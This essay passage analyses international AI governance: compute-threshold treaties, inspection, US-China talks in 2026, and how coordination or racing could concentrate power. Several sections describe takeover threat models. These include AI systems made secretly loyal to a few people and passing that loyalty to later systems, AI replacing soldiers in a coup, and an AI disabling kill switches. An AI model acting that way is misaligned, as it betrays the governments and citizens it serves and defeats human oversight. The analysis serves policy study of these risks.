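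Only the Montreal Protocol had all four. Nuclear weapons have enormous military value, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty has had partial success because bomb material is hard to make and the plants that make it are fairly easy to find. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that an agreement can fail badly when facilities are easy to hide and one government is determined to have the weapon.

Five cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. Governments are also most willing to ban what they no longer want, so an agreement may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. President Nixon, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons.

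States have kept important international agreements while giving up only limited powers, which is evidence against the claim that only a world government can restrain a dangerous technology. The record is less reassuring about weapons that a small group could make in secret, because no treaty has yet had to stop such weapons reliably.

### What inspectors could see of AI

Artificial intelligence has the first two features to a surprising extent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of these chips, which uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the many treaty proposals made since 2023 and finds that most would regulate models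 by the amount of computation used to train them. This is a rough measure of what a model can do, but outsiders can check it much more easily than the model's abilities.

AI mostly lacks the other two features. It has very high military and commercial value, and a government that wanted a general system would find a medical or driving system a poor substitute.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The book's website includes a 2025 draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic). That limit is a tenth of the level above which the European Union's AI Act treats models as a possible "systemic risk".

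Members would have 120 days to move large groups of AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors could visit. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025. Anyone could keep a smaller group unmonitored. One H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can do

16 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

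At that speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is more realistic for training, they would take about five years. A cheat who wanted to go well past the limit in a few months would need many more chips, which would make the building easier to find.

The protection is weaker against post-training, the further training of an existing model. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for this, and a hidden group of 16 chips could reach it in about six months. Many companies have also published their models for anyone to download, and inspectors can't find every copy.

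Better algorithms are another difficulty because they let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, which is about the recent rate according to Cunningham and colleagues, the same model would need a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years. The five-year run on 16 hidden chips would then take about ten weeks. Officials could lower the limits, but they would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods. That could slow the gains in efficiency, but such research is at least as hard to inspect as a biological laboratory.

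AI is more like nuclear technology as long as training needs a large data centre, and becomes more like biology as training needs less computation. An agreement on data centres could still provide valuable time, but inspection alone would probably not make the agreement last.

### Two draft treaties

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, drafted a conditional AI safety treaty. It would allow developers to continue as long as auditors found the risk acceptable.

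| | Draft from If Anyone Builds It | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for post-training; advance reports of training runs from 10²² | Strict oversight above a set amount of computation |
| Inspector | A new International Superintelligence Agency | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| Sanction | No AI chips for countries outside the treaty, and "Protective Actions" against dangerous development | Orders to pause development |

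The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ widely on where to put a threshold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. Some would add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI. This would create a joint monopoly, much like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

The conditional treaty would restrict developers less than a ban, but compliance would be harder to inspect. Inspectors enforcing a ban only have to establish how much computation someone used. Auditors under the conditional treaty would have to decide whether a model is safe, and also check the developer's management and its protection against theft. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to test a model reliably for every dangerous ability, and they quote the British government's AI institute as saying that its tests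 cannot certify a system as safe. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer should stop, and a government that wanted its companies to continue could cite the more favourable audit.

The inspectors would also have different relationships with governments. Most existing AI safety institutes belong to national governments, which makes the network quick to set up, but an institute might not stop its own country's leading company. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so the network would still need a Chinese member.

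The proposed superintelligence agency would be more independent. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto, so eight votes would always be enough to order a surprise inspection. In 1946 Baruch similarly demanded that the great powers give up their veto, and they may be just as reluctant to agree now. The agency's director could tighten the computing limits immediately in an emergency, although the council would have to approve the change within 30 days. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would give one official unusual power over a major industry.

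The two drafts differ most in their sanctions. An order to pause works only if the developer's own government enforces it. The draft on the book's website provides for governments that refuse. It would deny AI chips to countries that did not join, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs, and would let members take further action to stop dangerous development. Its notes compare the creation of one superintelligence with a "mass thermonuclear exchange". Yudkowsky had argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

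Such a severe penalty makes sense if one undetected success would kill everyone, but a nuclear-armed country might retaliate if its data centre were attacked. Governments would also have to agree beforehand that the data centre threatened the world. The threat of attack would be least credible against strong countries, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

### Would rivals simply cheat?

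Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, that the United States should reject binding limits on AI. Thierer opposes global control partly out of the same fear that rivals would ignore it. He and McBride make four main objections.

One objection to an AI treaty is that governments would struggle to agree on what it should achieve. People within one country already disagree about what makes an AI system "safe" or "fair", and governments with very different values will disagree more. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to write such values into AI. It is a weak objection to a limit on computation, since the parties can count operations without agreeing about fairness. It applies in part to the conditional treaty, because auditors need some shared idea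 of unacceptable risk.

McBride and Thierer also doubt that governments and companies would give inspectors enough access. They think checking compliance would often require access to a company's valuable models, data and code. A limit on chips avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. But even the draft treaty on the book's website would make developers hand over their training code for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Unlike an arms inspector, who can't take a missile away, an inspector with access to a model might be able to copy it. Access under the draft would be supervised and logged, but rival governments would have to trust those safeguards before they trusted the treaty.

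Their third objection is that nuclear weapons need scarce and bulky materials, while training advanced AI is quickly becoming affordable for more countries. They are right about AI of any fixed level of ability, as the 16-chip example shows. But the most capable systems still need enormous data centres, so inspectors would have more to inspect under an agreement made soon than under one made later.

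The most important objection is that some countries will cheat. McBride and Thierer write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", and that other countries would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for their view, but "never" goes too far. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963 and destroyed the missiles banned by the 1987 treaty, when other countries could see what it was doing. These examples support careful verification more than they support refusing to negotiate.

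The leading country would still give up a larger advantage than its rivals by signing a treaty. To sign, the United States would therefore need to believe either that its lead would not last or that winning the race would be dangerous even for the winner. McBride and Thierer doubt that AI is likely to create new dangers of mass destruction. Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to support giving up that advantage, no matter how good the inspections are.

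### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about dangerous AI but had not announced any limit on it that inspectors could check.

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments expected another exchange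 by the end of November.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were still setting up the incident channel. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported the speech on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that Bessent also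 wanted American companies to keep their lead.

This understanding is even weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which is at least in writing. The American broadcaster VOA notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. A person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might count as "involved". Compliance with even a better definition would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a missile launch whether a person or a machine made the decision.

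The two countries are also competing over the chips that a treaty would have to track. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was buying few of the less advanced chips it could still get, because it was trying to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to watch two separate industries, and the United States will have less power to cut off a violator's chip supply.

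Many more countries are taking part at the United Nations, but they have less influence over the leading developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary report in July, warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it (Xinhua, 2026, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*). One of its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In a later report on AI agents, the panel urged governments to introduce safeguards without waiting for a full scientific explanation of how accidents happen, according to *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* (TecnoAndroid).

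The AI panel could help governments agree on the danger, as scientists did before the ozone treaty. Those scientists could measure a hole in the ozone layer, but the panel has to assess systems that change within months, using evidence that often belongs to the companies that built them.

A few days after the preliminary report came out, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Concern has grown. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

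At the end of the Bridgetown summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants countries to test powerful models independently and to tell one another about serious accidents, but he isn't asking them all to adopt the same rules. The summit's organisers had not intended to negotiate a treaty. The Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the plan.

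French President Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept the principles of his "Paris Call for AI Security" before they can sell in the signatories' markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed it, according to dpa-AFX, in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron's proposal is closer to the trade measures of the Montreal Protocol than anything the United States and China have proposed. It would give companies a commercial reason to comply even without their own government's support, but it would not cover military laboratories or companies that keep their most powerful systems for their own use.

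Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also says AI needs watching. He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, so his successor will have to persuade them to join the framework.

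## Does coordination concentrate power more than its absence does?

A few people could end up with power over everyone else whether governments agree to control a dangerous technology or race to build it. The fair comparison is therefore between an agreement and what would happen without one. Today's balance of power would be a misleading baseline, because it may not last.

Suppose that without an agreement there is a 20 per cent chance that one country or company gains a decisive lead, and a 30 per cent chance that such a leader then dominates everyone else for good. The risk of permanent domination is 6 per cent. Now suppose that governments sign an agreement with an even chance of lasting. If it lasts, there is a 4 per cent chance that its officials or leading members come to dominate the rest. If it collapses, the original 6 per cent returns. The overall risk is

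0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 6% = 5%

In this case, the agreement makes domination slightly less likely, even without counting the catastrophes it might prevent. If the risk under a lasting agreement were 10 per cent, the total risk would be 8 per cent, and the agreement would have made domination more likely.

A critic of coordination has to show that a working agreement would be more likely than a race to end in domination, as these invented figures illustrate. Caplan could argue this consistently because he doubted that a technological leader could keep its monopoly for long. People who expect AI to give somebody a decisive lead cannot use his argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither restricting AI access to a few organisations nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the usual means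 of correction would fail.

### How control can concentrate power

Governments may want to use the information from inspections for other purposes. In 1999, American officials admitted that spies had worked under cover in the United Nations teams searching for Iraq's banned weapons. The teams had destroyed many weapons, but the admission gave other governments a good excuse to keep inspectors out. The danger of misuse depends on what the inspectors need to know. Counting AI chips reveals little about a country's citizens, while searching for home-made pathogens could expose almost everything about them.

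Whoever restricts a technology for safety reasons also decides who may benefit from it. After Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946, the United States stopped sharing most atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and Britain then built its own bomb. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department required Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government could do this without asking any other government. The case is a reason to worry about exclusive control, but hardly a reason to oppose coordination, since an agreement might have given the foreign users' governments a say.

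Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it for almost two years, and wrote several of its police powers into ordinary law. An international agency could also keep its emergency powers after a crisis, although the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers some protection by requiring the council's approval for emergency limits set by the agency's director.

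Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct. If an agency closes a laboratory because someone there has found a simple recipe for a pathogen, it cannot justify the closure by publishing the recipe. Outsiders then have trouble telling a necessary closure from a favour to a competing laboratory.

Companies can exploit that ignorance, and officials may depend on them for expertise. Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications system in the 1960s, relied on a private American company, COMSAT, to manage it for 15 years. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that telephone companies and other carriers received half of COMSAT's shares and had six representatives on its 15-member board. Some of these carriers also ran undersea cables, so COMSAT's board included competitors of the satellites it managed.

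Founding states can write their advantages into the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and the same five countries hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Each can veto any substantive decision, as Russia did in February 2022 when the Council tried to condemn its invasion of Ukraine. Other countries cannot easily remove these privileges, because amending either the treaty or the UN Charter requires the consent of all five. India has the world's largest population and has had nuclear weapons for decades, but it has neither a permanent seat nor recognition as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

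The great powers would probably not have joined the United Nations without the veto. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states already had nuclear weapons when it was written. Without the treaty, they would have kept their arsenals and more countries would probably have built their own. Control of nuclear weapons would then have been less concentrated, but nuclear war might well have been more likely. The better criticism of the veto and the treaty is that they fixed a ranking of countries at one moment and gave those at the top the right to stay there.

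### How a race can concentrate power

The faster a technology improves, the more a lead matters. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI takes over its own development and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes where this could lead. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do all economically useful work as well as people can. The argument has three steps:

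1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. The AGI speeds up research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, before anyone else catches up.
3. The project can then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and prevent them from developing superintelligence themselves.

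The project would in effect be a world government, although nobody had signed a treaty or voted for one. Forethought considers this possible but not certain, because it depends on how fast the acceleration is, how long it lasts and whether the project needs outside help. The obstacles that Cunningham and colleagues describe, such as stages of research that AI cannot speed up, could give others time to catch up.

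Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can monitor and seize it. A government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking machines. An alliance of governments would be harder still to stop, since it might own the entire chip supply chain and leave few strong countries outside. An agreement among only some countries can therefore spread power among its members while concentrating power in the group as a whole.

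Power could also shift within a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), examine how a few people might use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. People who attempt coups have always needed help from others. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city to reverse Gorbachev's reforms, but they gave up within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, coup leaders may no longer need people who could refuse to help them.

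Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. A few people in an AI company might make their systems secretly loyal to them. The systems would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought them, and could pass the loyalty on to later systems they helped build. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself. It could then use the equivalent of a huge expert workforce to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

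Davidson and colleagues propose rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities so that no small group has them alone. An army could also require its AI to obey the law rather than one commander. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar proposal for autonomous weapons, which he wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee.

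No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument rests on what future systems might do. It is most convincing if machines replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs. Mechanics and fuel suppliers could still refuse to support an army of drones that depended on them. A lack of international coordination is also not the only source of danger, because a country could comply fully with a treaty on AI development and still have a coup that used the systems it already had.

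A dispute in early 2026 shows how an independent company can obstruct a government. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that restricted the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the digital rights organization Global Partners Digital, recounts that the US government then announced it had stopped using Anthropic's products and designated the company a national security risk. The organization sees this as a reason for governments to agree on "red lines". Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own systems, and the government could buy from a less scrupulous supplier. But if the government had owned the only supplier, nobody outside the government could have refused.

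### One project or several?

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging AI projects to end a race between them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged theirs.

| Issue | Reasons for one project | Reasons for several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | The companies no longer compete | Governments can regulate the race, and companies may compete on safety |
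| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and allow a pause | China may merge its projects too, and bureaucracy may slow the American one |
| Theft of AI models | One project would have more money and better government protection | A more valuable target may attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Power | Rules could limit the project and let many companies sell its services | Rivals can expose wrongdoing, and customers have a choice |

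Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. The effect on China is especially hard to predict. A larger lead would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it hard to pause, however far ahead they were.

The strongest argument for several projects is that competition enforces itself. A company has to offer customers its better systems or lose business to rivals. A single project could adopt policies of selling access, publishing its risk assessments and staying out of politics, but its managers could abandon them once they had enough power to ignore the people who wrote the rules. A single project would also work more closely with the government, so fewer independent people would have both the skill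 to find a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it.

Having several projects also gives would-be dictators more opportunities. Suppose that each project has a 2 per cent chance of falling into their hands. With five projects, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Five projects are then safer than one only if the others can stop about four out of five coup attempts. They probably could if they were close behind, but not if the captured project had a long lead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, closely matched developers also take the most risks. The competition that protects people from a coup may therefore make an accident more likely, unless a regulator keeps safety standards high for all projects.

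### Four designs

International coordination can take forms other than a single project. Its effect on power depends on who may build the technology, who checks compliance, who can block a decision and what happens to a member that leaves.

| Design | Who may build the most dangerous systems | Who inspects | Who can block action | What a member loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual ban | Nobody | A joint agency | Whoever has enough votes in the agency | Trade in chips, and perhaps safety from attack |
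| Inspectorate | Any developer that follows the rules | An agency or a network of institutes | The developer's own government | Very little |
| Coalition of democracies | Companies in member countries | Members' regulators or approved testers | Each government at home | Access to shared chips |
| Shared project | Only the project | The project and its members | On major decisions in MacAskill's version, the United States or any four founders | Its vote and the right to buy advanced chips |

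Unlike other forms of coordination, a mutual ban gives nobody the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends such a ban partly as protection against domination. It predicts that without an agreement a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will build superintelligence with very little public oversight. That could give the company unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

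A ban still leaves some countries stronger than others. If countries keep their AI chips, the one with the most can break the ban fastest. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, giving others a chance to intervene, but everyone would also lose the chips' harmless uses. The proposal keeps the chips and depends on verification and a willingness to enforce the ban. It also accepts that governments may gain power over their own citizens, and relies on safeguards to prevent abuse. These safeguards would be weakest in countries whose courts can't already restrain the government, where people need them most.

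An inspectorate creates less new power than the other designs, but it does little to stop one developer from pulling ahead while obeying the rules. An inspectorate that tests only for safety might certify the system that later gives its owner a decisive lead. To prevent that, it would need rules on who may use the system as well as on how it behaves.

The coalition of democracies is closer to what American AI companies have proposed. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Under his proposal, a government could block a model that failed. He wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and protect it from political favouritism, since a government could otherwise use "safety" as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. He also proposed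 that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access.

### Ryan's objection to the coalition

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, welcomed the domestic half of Amodei's plan but rejected the international half. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that a coalition would lack the two things global rules most need. It could not verify what happened in countries outside it, where much of the danger may lie. It would also lack legitimacy in those countries, because they would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and poorer countries with weak hospitals might suffer most.

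Ryan would start a UN General Assembly process on how to verify AI agreements, and give the most exposed countries a central part in setting testing standards. He would draw on arms control to design checks that work between hostile governments. A body with wider membership than any coalition would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification is hard, as the failed talks on inspecting biological weapons showed, but sees this as a reason to begin early.

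The best counterargument was published five months before his article, in "AGI and World Government". Forethought argues there that the United States would never give every country an equal say, and that pressing for it might leave America to build AGI alone. It also thinks most of the gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Moving from a single ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending representation from several hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. A wider vote might even help authoritarians. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

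The argument about feasibility is good, but the arithmetic makes the exclusion look smaller than it is, since a factor of ten still leaves out nine in every ten people. Someone who wants a strong leader at home also does not necessarily want a foreign one, so the survey is weak evidence of how countries would vote on a world dictatorship.

Forethought would give outsiders major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. This might persuade some of them not to race, but Ryan objects that such plans treat poorer countries as recipients of benefits. Benefits also don't solve the problem of verification. The coalition could limit what outsiders build by controlling the supply of chips, but only until China or another country can make enough of its own. Amodei's September proposal to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them, is therefore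 a necessary part of his plan.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a shared project, an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could buy shares and join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

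The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train similar systems elsewhere without permission. Non-members that did not build their own AGI would receive some of the profits, access to the AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that tried to build their own would lose all trade related to AI.

Most of the design is meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. It would take six of the nine founders to unlock them.

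MacAskill suggests a method for this, called Shamir's Secret Sharing, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The key is hidden in a curve, and each founder gets one point on it. Any six points are enough to work out the curve, but five are not, just as it takes two points to fix a straight line. The method protects stored weights very well, but it helps less once the founders have unlocked the model and it is running, because whoever controls the building might then copy it. The kill switches have a similar weakness, since they work only if somebody uses them before soldiers or the AI itself can disable them. MacAskill also thinks the United States might refuse to accept them.

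*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one possible way to end a ban on advanced AI. Governments would keep the restrictions on everyone else while the project balanced development against safety. But the project might then be powerful relative to any single signatory. Governments would also first have to agree to create it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an international monopoly on superintelligence faces some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan.

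MacAskill is only tentatively in favour of his proposal, and says he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it. He worries about bureaucracy and the abuse of centralised power. He also now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively than he feared, and that companies will make it safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for taking development away from competing companies.

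The original Intelsat is encouraging in one respect, because a leading power gave up a dominant position on schedule. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 and could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted allies and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It accepted a temporary agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, and COMSAT began to hand over the management.

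But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it valued control most during the early decisions about what kind of satellite to use. It therefore gave up little by promising to share power later. With AGI, the early decisions might give the leading country an advantage that grows. That country would then have much less reason to keep a promise to share power.

### Shares of votes are not shares of power

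Countries can also misjudge how much influence they will have under the voting rules they accept. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes. We can measure each bloc's influence by listing every combination of blocs that can pass a decision and counting how many of those combinations would fail without that bloc.

| Votes needed | Combinations that can pass a decision | Times A is essential | Times B is essential | Times C is essential |
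|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 75% | A+B, A+B+C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| At least 85% | A+B+C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under a simple majority, A can block any proposal, because B and C together have only half the votes. B and C have equal influence, even though B has 50% more votes than C, because either can give A a majority and neither can pass anything without A.

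Raising the threshold to 75 per cent leaves C with no influence, even though it looks like a concession to the smaller members. A and C together have only 70 per cent, so A needs B's support, and with it A doesn't need C. At 85 per cent, all three have a veto and C has as much influence as A. A country that bargained only over its percentage could therefore win a larger share and still end up with less power.

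At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if there was no agreement after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply the extra votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

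MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, two points more than A has in the example. Those two points would let the United States pass any ordinary decision alone, leaving the other members with no formal influence on it. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass.

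Even the two-thirds rule could fail to restrain the United States. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares that the founders leave for later members, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only the shares that could vote, the American portion would rise to

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States could then make major decisions alone too. MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four could block a major decision. However, the draft treaty that Forethought published with it requires only two-thirds of the votes, which would leave the allies with an advisory role and no veto.

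Forethought wants to fix each country's share of votes in advance, because a country with AGI might otherwise multiply its votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. This is sensible, but after a few decades the fixed shares could be as outdated as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

A country's power also depends on what it can do besides vote. The Netherlands would have only a small share of the votes, but it could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States might lose a vote and ignore the result if it had the engineers, half of the data centres and a way to bypass the kill switches. Voting rules protect weaker members only while those members can make the strongest one obey.

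### Safeguards and their costs

A narrow mandate gives an authority fewer ways to abuse its position. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially AI research, and to encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies might accept this more readily, and the project would not control every use of AI. But an AI good at writing software for hospitals may also be good at writing software for AI research, and Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two abilities. A narrow mandate also leaves the authority powerless against dangers its drafters did not foresee.

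Expiry dates force members to justify an authority's powers again. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends them for any authority that people give to AI systems. MacAskill would require a permanent agreement to replace his project's first one within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But a cheat can prepare in secret and wait for the controls to lapse. Members also have to decide what happens if the negotiations fail. The race may resume if the powers end automatically, but if they continue, whoever benefits from them has a reason to make the negotiations fail.

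Splitting an authority's functions means no single body can both accuse a country and punish it. "The Digital Gorilla" also proposes independent oversight bodies that can compel others to hand over documents, and publicly owned AI so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies. How well the split works depends on how many bodies have to agree. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of people who want to misuse it and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified request to act.

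| Rule | Chance that abusers can act | Chance that a justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree protects very well against abuse, but it would stop more than a quarter of the actions the authority ought to take. Requiring any two to agree reduces both dangers. These results assume the bodies are independent. If one government appoints all three, the split may offer little protection against that government. Even a good arrangement takes time, as do the several consents that Bostrom suggested for surveillance.

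A right to leave is the strongest protection for a member that fears domination, but it also weakens enforcement the most. If an AI treaty copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months' notice, a country with enough chips to build a dangerous system in two months could obey every rule until it left, then finish the system before the others had agreed on a response. Members could demand longer notice or keep inspecting a departing country's chips for several years, though a powerful country might refuse. Countries that left MacAskill's project would lose the right to buy advanced chips. This would discourage cheating but also make it harder for a small founding country to leave if the United States began to misuse the project.

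## Can a world without a dominant ruling group last?

Expiry dates, divided powers and a right to leave might stop an authority from dominating its members for a generation or two. Protection against permanent domination would have to last much longer, and it isn't obvious that any political order can provide it.

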